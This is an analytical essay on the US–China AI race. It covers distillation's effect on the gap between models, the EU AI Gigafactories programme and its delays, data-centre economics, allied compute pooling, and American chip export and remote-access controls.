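The best-known estimate of how much distillation has helped trailing developers appears in an August 2026 report from the Institute for Progress. Fist and colleagues put the American advantage in compute at about tenfold and the American lead in models at about eight months. They say stopping distillation could lengthen that lead by about seven months, a figure they attribute to an estimate from American industry.

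ChinaTalk describes a later estimate by the same think tank, which starts from its 16-to-one compute ratio and counts what Chinese laboratories rent abroad. Based on how capability has grown with compute in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. Using evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments with R1, the think tank estimates that distillation halves that lead to about 6.5 months, close to the observed gap. 80,000 Hours compares the effect of distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

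The two versions are hard to reconcile. The August figures imply that, without distillation, a tenfold advantage would give a 15-month lead, while the later figures imply that a larger advantage would give a shorter lead of 13 months.

The later estimate also depends heavily on the ratio of 16. If a 16-fold advantage is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth 3.25 months. The table applies that rate to other ratios and subtracts the observed gap of 6.5 months.

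| American advantage in compute | Lead from compute alone | Months left for copying to explain |
|---|---|---|
| 5x | 7.5 months | 1.0 |
| 10x | 10.8 months | 4.3 |
| 16x | 13.0 months | 6.5 |

The fivefold ratio in the AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* compares national totals, and it leaves almost nothing for copying to explain. The ratio of 16 compares laboratories, which makes it more relevant if it is accurate.

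The R1 experiments are separate evidence that distillation helps, so the case for copying doesn't rest only on the part of the gap that compute fails to explain. But if the compute ratio were five and distillation gave China 6.5 months, Chinese models would be only one month behind. Some other factor would have to be slowing them, such as the slow spread of new methods, which can make a fivefold compute advantage worth about a year. Subtracting 6.5 months from that year leaves 5.5, which is again close to the observed gap. The gap alone is therefore not enough to determine whether copying is worth one month or six.

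The other published figures also provide little independent support. Saif Khan, apparently the same person who co-wrote the August report, told Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation. ChinaTalk bases its figure of 13 to 14 months on the Institute for Progress estimate, and suspects that copying is worth slightly more than 6.5 months because distillation is only one way to copy. It also thinks the true American lead is about two months longer than the seven months Epoch AI measures from release dates, because American companies hold their best models back for longer. If compute alone is worth 13 months and the true lead is nine, copying can account for only four months.

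Epoch AI guesses that the saving is several-fold, which makes a gain of a few months likely. The full 6.5 months is possible but less well supported. If the 6.5-month figure is right, American companies' decisions about whom to serve and how much of a model's reasoning to show could affect China's lag as much as a fourfold change in its chip supply.

### Why a follower may not overtake

Training a model only to match another model's answers gives no reason to expect it to surpass that model. Epoch AI therefore thinks a lab with little compute could pass the frontier only by innovating faster than its rivals. It doubts this will happen, because richer labs can run more experiments and pay more for talent. Google and OpenAI developed most of the important advances behind current models, including the first reasoning models.

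ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, has reportedly given up distillation for this reason. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July 2026 that it would not use the technique to improve its models. According to a paraphrase by the Chinese technology blog LatePost, quoted in Hindustan Times, he said that distillation could at best keep closing the gap and that truly surpassing the leaders would be difficult. He acknowledged that ByteDance was falling behind as a result. ByteDance can afford to fall behind because it has other income. Start-ups such as Moonshot have to keep releasing new models to raise money, as Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* explains, so they would find the same choice much harder.

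From the 1960s, Soviet officials had engineers copy American computer chips, a policy that the historian Chris Miller blames in *Chip War* for keeping the Soviet industry behind. By the time Soviet factories had mastered one chip, American firms were making better ones. The factories also lacked materials and machines that they could not get from stolen designs. Copying an AI model's skills is easier, because the model's answers contain much of what the follower needs, but the leader still keeps improving its models in the meantime.

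The argument is weaker for a follower that also does its own research. Copying can bring it close enough for a single discovery to put it ahead, and it can spend the money it saves on that research. Kimi K3 took first place on Arena's coding leaderboard within hours of its launch, although a joint American and British government assessment put it about six months behind in cybersecurity.

Automated research could help either the leaders or the developers trailing them. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes MiniMax's claim that its M2.7 model assisted in its own training. A model that gained some of its skill through distillation might in this way help produce original discoveries. But researchers at Chinese laboratories suggest that AI systems capable of building their successors may need sophisticated infrastructure that distillers won't have. The leaders could also run more copies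 of better models.

### If American developers slowed down

ChinaTalk is more hopeful about an American slowdown than the many people who expect Chinese developers to continue at about the same speed and eventually take the lead. It argues that the United States would probably lose only part of its lead if it limited what its companies can use, such as compute or AI that automates AI research, and that making companies test new models for longer before release would probably preserve the true lead and might widen it.

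A simple calculation shows how much the answer depends on copying. Suppose that Chinese developers would be 13 months behind using only their own resources, and that copying always halves their distance from the best American model, leaving them 6.5 months behind. If American progress stopped, their own work would continue at full speed, but they would have less to copy as the gap shrank, so it would close by only half a month each month. After six months the American lead would be 3.5 months, compared with two weeks if Chinese developers kept up their present pace.

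The table gives the time until Chinese developers draw level.

| Assumption about Chinese developers | American progress stops | American progress halves |
|---|---|---|
| They keep their present pace | 6.5 months | 13 months |
| They would be 13 months behind without copying | 13 months | 26 months |
| They would be 7.5 months behind without copying | 7.5 months | 15 months |

The last row uses the lead that compute alone would give at a five-to-one ratio. On that assumption, the usual fear is nearly right and a long American pause would be risky. ChinaTalk's reassuring conclusion about limits therefore depends on the same uncertain ratio as the 13-month estimate.

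The calculation leaves out effects in both directions. Some of the progress Chinese developers make with their own resources comes from American methods, so they might slow down more than the table assumes. But if the best American model stayed the same for a year, Chinese developers would have more time to learn from it and might close more than half the gap. The Chinese government might also put far more money or compute into a race it suddenly had a chance of winning.

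Release delays work differently because American companies would keep improving their models in private. In ChinaTalk's example, learning from American models saves Chinese developers about six months, and American laboratories hold back each model for an extra six months. Chinese developers lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the gap between the two countries' public models hardly changes, while the unreleased American models move further ahead.

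If copying closes only half the distance, the same delay sets Chinese models back by three months instead of six. The true American lead grows from 6.5 to 9.5 months, but the lead among public models shrinks to 3.5 months. A government that judged the race by public rankings might end the delays even though they were widening the true lead.

Longer delays would also cost American companies revenue, some of which pays for compute, although ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese firms would necessarily gain the lost sales. A delay would not stop researchers from changing jobs or spies from stealing an unreleased model. ChinaTalk itself warns that nobody knows exactly what a slowdown would look like and that every version involves trade-offs.

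### Tighter defences since autumn 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning from users and do more to detect attempts to extract it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%, and it may give up about 5 to 7% of its revenue as a result. OpenAI says its testers' success in recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%.

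These are the companies' own figures, and Anthropic can count only the collection it detects. Even a large percentage cut may leave a useful amount of data. The five firms in Anthropic's September report averaged about 36 million messages a month. A 99% cut would leave 360,000 a month, and DeepSeek's small model made its large gain on 800,000 examples in total. But matching a frontier model takes far more data than that, and a message does not always provide one useful example.

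Hiding a model's reasoning does least to prevent copying in programming, because the finished code is valuable in itself and a developer can test whether it works. Chinese firms seem to have copied most in this area. MiniMax's collection focused on agentic programming tasks, and Alibaba's on software engineering and other long tasks. Anthropic expects people to find ways around its defences.

If the defences hold and the 13-month estimate is right, the gap should grow by several months as American models improve and the data that Chinese firms have already collected goes out of date. ChinaTalk's December figure of six to seven months relies mainly on Epoch AI's average since 2023, so it cannot show whether the gap has begun to grow. Tom's Hardware, citing The Information, reports that DeepSeek is now struggling with hidden reasoning.

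The test does not isolate the effect of losing distilled data, because in November the United States also restricted the computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad. Chan, whom Lin quotes, expects the loss of distilled data to affect smaller updates first, since these depend on post-training, and the loss of rented chips to do more damage to flagship models, which need large pre-training runs. Zhipu's next flagship, GLM-5.5, was due in November and is late. One of Reuters' sources said the chip restrictions could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later, so the delay is better evidence of a chip shortage than of the value of copying.

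## When joint projects turn shared resources into working systems

Developers that copy still need chips. Countries that can't afford a frontier cluster on their own could share the cost of one. The European Union (EU) is trying something like this, and its programme reached an early milestone in the same month as a private American project.

### Two projects from June 2025

*The Compute Coalition*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment think tank (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), compares OpenAI's data centre at Abilene, Texas, with the European Commission's planned AI Gigafactories, large computing sites that the EU, national governments and private companies would pay for together. In June 2025 Abilene received its first Nvidia chips, and the Commission received 76 non-binding expressions of interest in the gigafactories. By December Abilene was running about 100,000 chips,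 while the Commission was still preparing to invite bids. By June 2026 nobody had started building a gigafactory.

| Date | The European programme |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | The Commission announces the gigafactories |
| June 2025 | Companies and governments send 76 expressions of interest |
| End of 2025 | The first target date for inviting bids passes |
| Early 2026 | The EU adopts the regulation that lets it fund the sites |
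| 30 July 2026 | Bidding opens, with a deadline of 12 November |
| 22 October 2026 | News of a new deadline, 3 December |
| 5 November 2026 | The deadline for medium-sized sites moves to 4 February 2027 |
| 25 November 2026 | The deadline for large sites moves to 30 December |

Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) linked the October postponement to a lack of bids. The lack of bids means little by itself, because three weeks remained and companies often bid at the last moment. The reasons for the November postponements are more informative. EuroHPC JU, the joint body that buys supercomputers for the EU and its member states, runs the competition. In its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), it gave member states longer to complete their budget procedures for the medium-sized sites and told existing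 bidders to resubmit their bids. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reported that bidders for the large sites needed more time to prepare.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, called the first postponement very regrettable, but said projects worth billions require several countries and companies to work together. ECO's *Futura gigafábrica de IA recebe autorização para ligação à rede elétrica* (2026) reports that she expected the projects to start in about a year. The Commission still plans to choose the winners in early 2027. Each site must open within 18 months of its contract, so a site contracted in mid-2027 could open as late as the end of 2028, three years after Abilene reached 100,000 chips.

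The programme is also small by frontier standards. According to Holland High Tech, it would support up to four medium-sized sites with at least 75,000 AI chips each and three large ones with at least 100,000 each. Those minimums add up to 600,000 chips. If each chip had 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, which is roughly right for Nvidia's 2025 chips, they would equal 1.5 million H100s, slightly less than OpenAI alone was using at the end of that year.

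This was about 8% of the world's AI compute at the time. If the world total keeps tripling each year, the same amount will be about 0.3% by the end of 2028. Newer chips will be several times as powerful, which might raise the programme's share to 1%. The planned investment is €30 billion over several years. In the third quarter of 2026, the five largest American owners of AI chips were spending that much about every two weeks.

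### From money to a running cluster

Before a cluster can run, its builders need a site, permits, electricity, chips, a company to operate it and customers to pay for it. Electricity often takes longest. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report grid-connection waits of up to ten years in the Netherlands, up to seven in Germany and northern Virginia, and three to five in Spain. Even after the grid operator approves a project, large transformers in North America take more than two years on average to arrive.

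Builders can shorten the wait by generating power on site, usually with gas turbines. Abilene got its first turbine permit within two weeks of applying, and its first phase was operating about 16 months after construction began. At New Carlisle, Indiana, builders of a cluster for Amazon and Anthropic worked on construction and air-quality permits at the same time, and had nearly 500 megawatts (MW) available within 18 months. That site appears to have more computing power than all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined.

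A single owner also has to go through these steps. SpaceX wants to build a $50 billion campus in Arizona that could eventually draw 6,000 MW. *Elon Musk picks a big name for massive AI data center* reports that in late November the project still needed zoning approval, SpaceX had not said publicly where the electricity would come from, and residents had booed the company's presentation. SpaceX's xAI says it built its first Colossus cluster in Memphis in four months, so the same management can build quickly in one place and still face delays elsewhere.

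Abilene was also a joint project. Crusoe built the site, and Oracle supplied the computing equipment. OpenAI had committed to using it before the chips arrived, and private partners can move quickly when they know who the customer is.

The gigafactories depend on a longer series of public decisions. The EU first had to adopt a regulation, as Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains. Eighteen member states then joined EuroHPC JU in an agreement to buy computing time from the winners, and each government needs approval for its own spending. If each government independently had a 95% chance of finishing on time, there would be only a 40% chance that all 18 did. A programme that waits for every member is therefore likely to be late even if each is fairly reliable.

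Much of the promised money also depends on later decisions. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* gives the maximum EU contribution for each site.

| | Sites | First phase, per site | Second phase, per site | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 4 | €100 million | €400 million | €2 billion |
| Large | 3 | €200 million | €800 million | €3 billion |

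The first phase adds up to €1 billion, the amount Stan (2026) describes as committed in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*. The other €4 billion depends on the EU budget for 2028 to 2034, which governments have not yet agreed. Member states are supposed to match the EU money. The Commission originally planned €20 billion of public support, twice the present figure, according to e15's *Evropský sen o AI gigatovárnách vázne na papírování*.

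Portugal, for example, has been negotiating a joint AI gigafactory bid with Spain since the spring. Its government has authorised up to €200 million for computing time between 2027 and 2033 and expects EuroHPC JU to match it in the first phase, according to ABC Color's *Portugal declara de interés estratégico la candidatura a una gigafábrica de IA* (2026). Together these contributions would cover a tenth of the roughly €4 billion cost of the Portuguese part of the project. In late November, Portugal guaranteed its site a grid connection of up to 260 megavolt-amperes, enough for a data centre somewhat larger than Abilene was at the end of 2025. That guarantee may be worth more to investors than the money, since a subsidy from another country could not have provided it.

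Private partners must find the rest and hope that customers will come. Fakti's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, a summary of reporting by the news site Reporter, cites industry sources who doubt that many European companies want to rent chips to train their own models. These sources also object to a requirement to divide capacity equally between training models and running them, because they think customers want closer to 30% for training and 70% for running. The Commission says public money will cover 34% of costs, but according to Reporter it pays only for chips. If the 34% is a share of the chip bill, and chips and related equipment make up 70 to 80% of the cost of building a data centre, public money would cover about 24 to 27% of that cost, not counting electricity and staff.

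These sources are anonymous, and companies hoping for subsidies have a reason to complain about the terms. But some possible bidders have been similarly cautious in public. Deutsche Telekom is considering a bid but remains wary of the economics, according to TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance*. By contrast, the Czech company České Radiokomunikace is already building the data centre near Prague that it has offered as a gigafactory, and plans to open it even if its bid loses. It can start now because it doesn't have to wait for the other partners to decide.

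### What a year's delay costs

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated how much delays matter using a financial model of a hypothetical 100 MW data centre in ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the United Kingdom and the United States. For each country, the model combines construction costs, equipment, electricity, taxes and revenue over 12 years, plus the site's value at the end. The US data centre is worth about $10 billion. The table shows how much of that value various changes would remove.

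| Change to the American data centre | Loss ($ millions) |
|---|---|
| Opens 18 months late | 877 |
| Opens a year late | 543 |
| Electricity costs twice as much | 441 |
| Opens six months late | 353 |
| State ends its tax incentives | 338 |
| Opens three months late | 178 |
| Government imposes moderate tariffs on servers | 172 |

A year's delay is therefore worse for the owner than a doubling of electricity prices. At full capacity the site would earn more than $2 billion a year. The loss from the delay is much smaller because most of that revenue arrives late instead of being lost. Any investment worth $10 billion would lose about as much if all its returns came a year later and investors discounted future money at just under 6% a year.

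Speed also largely determines the countries' ranking. The model assumes that a typical project takes 22 months from approval to first operation in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The UAE comes first, the United States second and Germany last. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall to fifth, and if they took nine months less, it would come first. If India built a year faster, it would rise from fifth to second. The base case leaves out the war between the United States and Iran, and the paper estimates that a long war could push the UAE to sixth.

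Small differences between countries can produce these changes in rank. The UAE's advantage over the United States is only 3.5% of the data centre's value, while a 5% rise in revenue would add about 8.5%. The losses from delay also rise unevenly in the table. The first six months cost $353 million, the next six $190 million and the six after that $334 million, so the exact figures are unreliable.

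Phillips-Robins and colleagues call their conclusions tentative. They used mostly public data, although much of the relevant information is private, and based the timelines partly on announced projects that may still run late. They also left early planning out of the timelines and assumed the builder chooses a favourable region, such as Texas. A 100 MW site is no longer large enough to train a frontier model, and the ten countries don't include China.

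The model estimates an investor's return, so it probably understates how much delay matters in the capability race. Opening a year late may reduce a site's value to its owner by only 5%, but if the world's compute triples in that year, the site provides a third of the share of world compute it would have had. A developer that gets *all* its compute a year late falls a year behind. The paper mentions this compounding effect but doesn't quantify it.

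The results also raise doubts about what governments should pool. If data centres are as profitable as the model suggests, private investors will pay for them wherever they can open soon, and public money adds little. Permits and grid connections are scarcer than money. Partner countries can't provide them by contributing to a common fund, but each can offer its own sites.

### Proposals for an allied project

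Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a joint public-private project led by the United States. Access to advanced chips would give US allies a reason to join. Belfield expects such a project to be safer and more legitimate than one run by a technology company or a single state, but accepts that institutions like this could take years or decades to build.

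The allies would add surprisingly little compute. With 75% of the world total in the United States and 15% in China, everyone else has about 10%. Even if all of that went to the allied project, American compute would rise by 13%. At 15-fold annual growth in effective compute, this is worth

ln(85/75) / ln(15) = 0.046 years,

or about 17 days. Merging the American developers would gain several months, as calculated earlier, and would not require any allies.

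Allies could matter more for future growth. The United States, its allies and India together generate nearly three times as much electricity as the United States does alone. If grid queues or local opposition stop new construction in the United States, sites in Canada or northern Europe could keep the bloc's compute growing. Phillips-Robins and colleagues therefore recommend a loose network of countries that make it easier to build in one another's territory, without a common budget or a formal organisation. The American government's Pax Silica group has a similar aim for the supply chain. Such a network would increase the bloc's R without a joint model, and most of the new compute would probably still go to American developers.

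### What middle powers can get without leading

Middle powers are states with substantial wealth and skill but no realistic chance of matching the United States or China at the frontier. The Brookings Institution, another American think tank, has argued that they can still keep a choice of suppliers. A country with enough chips to run models, and staff who can test and adapt them, can change suppliers if its current one raises prices or cuts off access.

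Open-weight models make this more plausible, because a government can keep running a model it has already downloaded. The best open-weight models trail the frontier by a few months, which most hospitals and tax offices will hardly notice, but military planners and cybersecurity agencies might. Governments that don't trust Chinese models also have fewer to choose from.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues think that countries gain some leverage from having data centres on their own soil, because they can tax, inspect and regulate them. They suggest that even a single-digit share of world compute could be enough to do others serious harm if its owner could credibly threaten to switch it off. But a data centre that an American company runs in Europe doesn't automatically give Europeans control of the models in it. The EU had less than 5% of the world's most powerful AI computing in 2025, and its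 governments would find it hard to threaten to switch off machines that their own companies need.

Mistral is Europe's best example of a single firm that competes without a joint public project. Three researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded it in Paris in April 2023, and it released its first model that September. The EU took more than twice as long to go from expressions of interest to a call for bids. But Mistral's first model was small and cheap to train, so its quick release is weak evidence of how quickly the company could build a frontier model.

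In September 2025 investors put €1.7 billion into Mistral, most of it from ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-making machines. Anthropic raised about 50 times as much in the first nine months of 2026. A developer with one-fiftieth of another's compute would be about 17 months behind at the usual rate of growth. Mistral can stay closer than that by copying methods and concentrating on a few uses, and it gives European customers another supplier. But even with good management, it still needs money on an American scale.

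### Two forms of pooling that worked

The chip supply chain combines the skills of several allied countries without a joint project. Nvidia designs AI chips in the United States, and TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. TSMC uses ASML's lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns, and other equipment from American and Japanese firms. South Korean companies supply much of the memory. In 2025, China probably made only 1 to 4% as many AI chips as the United States and its suppliers, according to estimates that Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite.

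Free riding is a smaller problem here because each firm sells a product to the next and gets paid only if it delivers, so no committee has to decide how much each country should contribute. Companies have sometimes pooled money too. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung bought shares in ASML and helped fund its work on extreme ultraviolet lithography. All three were future customers, so they knew what they would get. Even so, large-scale production with the new machines began only around 2019.

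This arrangement works well for a component that many buyers want, but it leaves every member dependent on the others. If one essential supplier stops, production of the finished chips stops too. Contributing an essential part also doesn't give a country a matching share of the result. Europe makes machines needed to produce the most advanced chips at scale, yet it has very little of the world's AI compute.

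The Anglo-American atomic programme put scientists from different countries under one command. In July 1941 the British MAUD committee concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible, and its report helped persuade the American government to pursue one seriously. Britain could not spare the money or factories to build one during the war. The American project soon overtook the British one, and in January 1943 American officials sharply restricted what they shared with Britain.

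Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt restored cooperation with the Quebec Agreement in August 1943. Each country promised never to use the atomic bomb against the other, and not to use it against anyone else or pass information to outsiders without the other's consent. A joint committee in Washington supervised the arrangement, but the project already had a single commander, General Leslie Groves of the US Army. British scientists moved to American laboratories and worked within his organisation. The first test took place in July 1945, 23 months after the agreement.

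The programme cost about $2 billion, and the United States paid nearly all of it, so its success is weak evidence for pooling national budgets. Britain mainly contributed the early push and a small number of rare specialists. In the product R × s × e, Britain added little to R but something to e. The same may be true of allies in AI, since a few dozen excellent researchers could matter more to a joint project than 17 days' worth of chips.

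Britain also gave up control. The agreement let the American president decide what commercial benefit Britain would receive after the war. In 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which ended most of the sharing, and Britain had to build its own bomb, which it tested in 1952. An ally that sends its best AI researchers to an American project would face the same risk, because the country with the data centres could keep the model.

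### When pooled resources fail to become capability

Joint public funding has produced working computers in Europe before. JUPITER, a supercomputer at Jülich in Germany, was among the world's ten most powerful in November 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). The EU paid half its cost and Germany paid the rest. One research centre operates it, mainly for scientists, so no one had to promise investors a profit. It is also much smaller than a gigafactory. The rules for gigafactories require three to four times as many advanced chips as Europe's most powerful existing AI centres have, which implies that those centres have about 25,000 each.

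JUPITER shows that governments can build computers together, so an inability to do so can't explain the gigafactories' delays. The gigafactory programme is larger and has more partners whose decisions depend on one another. Investors want to know how much the public will pay, governments need their budgets approved, and customers need an opening date before they can commit. A partner with enough money to start alone can get the project moving, as OpenAI's commitment did at Abilene. Without such a partner, the project can stall even if every participant acts sensibly.

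Even when such a project is finished, its chips may not produce one strong model. EuroHPC JU wants the gigafactories to serve researchers, public authorities, start-ups and established companies. This is a reasonable use of public money, but it divides the compute among many users, so s stays small for each. Some bids also divide the hardware among sites. Telia and Nokia's consortium plans to spread a gigafactory across Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden. This would make it less vulnerable to a power failure and give it more sources of electricity, but it would also make training one large model across the sites harder, because distant chips would have to exchange data throughout the run.

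National interests also shape the choice of partners. Key4biz's *Gigafactory AI, più che le città si candidano le partecipate di Stato* reports that Italy is building its bid around companies in which the state has influence, such as TIM, Poste Italiane, Eni and Leonardo. Spain's consortium includes the national and Catalan governments. Both countries have good local reasons for choosing their partners, but the ability to train a frontier model is not one of them.

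For a gigafactory to produce a frontier AI system, the participating governments would have to let a single developer, probably from only one of their countries, use most of its chips for months at a time. Britain accepted a similar bargain in 1943, when it had no prospect of building an atomic bomb alone before the war ended.

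## How governments change the size of each bloc

A government can also improve its bloc's position by making the rival bloc smaller. Since 2022 the United States has tried to do this with export controls, which are legal limits on selling chips, chip-making equipment or related services abroad. China's government has also refused some American chips that its companies could have bought. A bloc's total compute, R, depends partly on its wealth and industry, but much of China's depends on decisions that a few officials made and could reverse.

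### Four years of American controls

American controls at first covered chip-making equipment and particular companies, such as Huawei. In October 2022 the Commerce Department extended them to advanced AI chips in general. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) and National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describe many of the later changes. Chinese buyers or the Chinese government soon countered most of them.

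| Date | American decision | Response |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Bars sales of advanced AI chips to China | Nvidia designs weaker chips for Chinese buyers |
| October 2023 | Tightens the limits and covers Chinese companies' purchases in other countries | Data centres in Southeast Asia buy chips and rent them to Chinese companies |
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20, one of the weaker chips | Smuggling grows, and more training moves abroad |
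| July 2025 | Allows H20 sales again | China restricts H20 imports |
| January 2026 | Considers sales of the stronger H200 case by case | China in effect blocks most H200 imports |
| November 2026 | Limits renting by Chinese companies | Moonshot looks for computing power in Europe |

Renting chips grew because the 2023 rule did not explicitly mention it. A Chinese company could not legally buy the best chips, but it could rent them in data centres, even in the United States, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out. After the H20 restriction, Alibaba and ByteDance trained their newest models in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia, according to TechSpot.

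The AI Diffusion Rule, the most ambitious American rule, would have affected the size of every bloc. The outgoing Biden administration issued it in January 2025. It required licences for advanced chips worldwide, favoured 18 countries and limited the chips available to data centres in many others. Companies had until 15 May to comply. The Trump administration then told officials not to enforce it, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The election therefore changed how many chips other countries could buy, although the United States had the same chips and factories under both presidents.

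The H200 decision shows how much a single licensing policy can change the balance of computing power. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimated that, with no exports or smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much computing power as China from chips made in 2026. Unlimited H200 sales would cut that ratio to between 1.2 and 6.7. If these ratios lasted long enough to apply to each country's whole stock of chips, and effective compute kept growing 15-fold a year, a US lead of 13 to 17 months would shrink to between one and eight months.

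The United States limited H200 sales to China from the start. Exporters must show that American buyers won't lose out, and the chips must be independently tested in the United States. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* adds that licences reportedly limit each customer to 75,000 H200s. The Chinese government then restricted purchases to create demand for Chinese chips, but made exceptions for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Many H200s are reportedly in Hong Kong, so Beijing could quickly increase China's compute by letting them in.

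### Where China's compute comes from

In October 2026 the Institute for Progress estimated that China had access to the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The table combines that total with the think tank's shares for rented and smuggled chips, which Hindustan Times reports. The first row is the total minus the rented and smuggled chips.

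| Source | H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese production and legal imports | about 2.7 million | 58% |
| Chips rented abroad | about 1.0 million | 22% |
| Smuggled chips | about 0.9 million | 20% |

Chinese production used to be by far the smaller part of the first row. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, compare the 200,000 Ascend 910B chips that Huawei reportedly made in 2024 with the roughly one million Nvidia chips that reached China legally that year. An Ascend 910B has about a third of an H100's computing power, so Huawei's output equaled only about 70,000 H100s.

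Epoch AI has made the most detailed estimate of chip smuggling, with a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025 and a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One method starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors and journalists say have gone missing or left legitimate supply chains, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. Epoch AI guesses that about a quarter of the smuggling comes to light. The other method multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by how much each sells.

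The methods give reasonably close medians of 530,000 and 700,000. But both rely on guesses about what investigators miss, and almost nine-tenths of the alleged total in the first method comes from two cases that have not yet been proven in court.

Epoch AI's figures imply that China had acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 through legal imports and its own production. Smuggling added 660,000, and renting added perhaps another million. That makes about 2.9 million, close to the 2.8 million in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which also counts rented chips. Smuggling and renting together therefore multiplied China's compute by about 2.4. At 15-fold annual growth, this is worth

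ln(2.4) / ln(15) = 0.32 years,

or nearly four months. Across Epoch AI's range for smuggling, the answer varies only from about three months to five.

These two routes also change the ratio between the blocs. China had about 13% of the world's compute with them and would have had 5 or 6% without them. If the United States had 75%, its advantage was a little under six to one, but would have been nearly 14 to one if the controls had stopped both routes. This assumes that Chinese companies would not have found other chips instead.

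All these totals are rough. ChinaTalk is confident in its estimate only to within a factor of ten, an uncertainty it attributes to the secrecy around renting and smuggling.

### The November limits on renting

The Commerce Department's new rule, in effect since 19 November 2026, requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the legal measure of a chip's power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that linked data centres count together and that renting through an intermediary does not avoid the limit. The threshold equals about 760 H100s, far too few to train a frontier model. Lin reports that some operators that already serve Chinese customers need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue.

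The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for qualifying American companies. It makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have foreign factories produce advanced chips.

ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips make up a fifth of China's compute but a third of what it can use to train its most advanced models, because the rented chips are in larger clusters. In its model, each additional 10% of rented compute that the rule blocks sets China's frontier compute back by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028, so the six months in the title would require the rule to block about half.

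A six-month delay in compute sets models back by less than six months. The Institute for Progress expected China's compute to nearly double in 2027. If it doubles each year, a six-month delay leaves Chinese developers with 1/√2, or 71%, of the compute they would have had. If their algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, their effective compute grows sixfold a year, and they can make up the difference in a little over two months. ChinaTalk also expects the gap between models to be narrower than the gap in compute.

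Even this depends mostly on how the rule is enforced. The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, and it exempts compute used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose which videos to show. ByteDance is probably the customer that supplies 69% of DayOne's revenue, and DayOne runs the two largest rental sites in Johor, Malaysia. If officials interpret the exemption broadly, much of that capacity could remain available to ByteDance.

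The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had advised that selling computing capacity as a service was not subject to its export rules. The department had also supported a bill to give it the power to regulate such sales, which the House passed in January 2026. It now maintains that the 2023 rule covered renting all along.

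National resources do not explain why the rule appeared when it did. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work, although the Commerce Department is responsible for export controls. It also reports that Rush Doshi, a former White House official, attributed the decision to a scandal at Nvidia that month. ByteDance and Alibaba had applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Southeast Asia, and that autumn the Commerce Department returned the applications without acting on them. Those chips would have roughly doubled the compute that China gets from abroad.

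### Chinese models due in late 2026 and 2027

The new rule can explain little of the delay to Zhipu's GLM-5.5 so far, because it had been in force for only a few days when the model fell behind schedule. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, cites a person who blamed the delay partly on American safeguards against distillation and thought the rule could lengthen the delay. Zhipu meanwhile released GLM-5.4, a redesign of a smaller model.

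Moonshot is more exposed because it rents the computing power it trains on, mostly abroad. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 the following January and K3 in July 2026. Another person told Reuters that K4 might not appear until about the middle of 2027, and that the usual six-month gap between major releases could grow to a year or more if Moonshot lost all its foreign computing power. The Information reported that Moonshot has already abandoned a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia.

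Anonymous people made these forecasts before the deadline for existing operators. Tencent's president has given better evidence by saying publicly that training of the company's Hunyuan models will slow and updates will be late, though he did not say how late.

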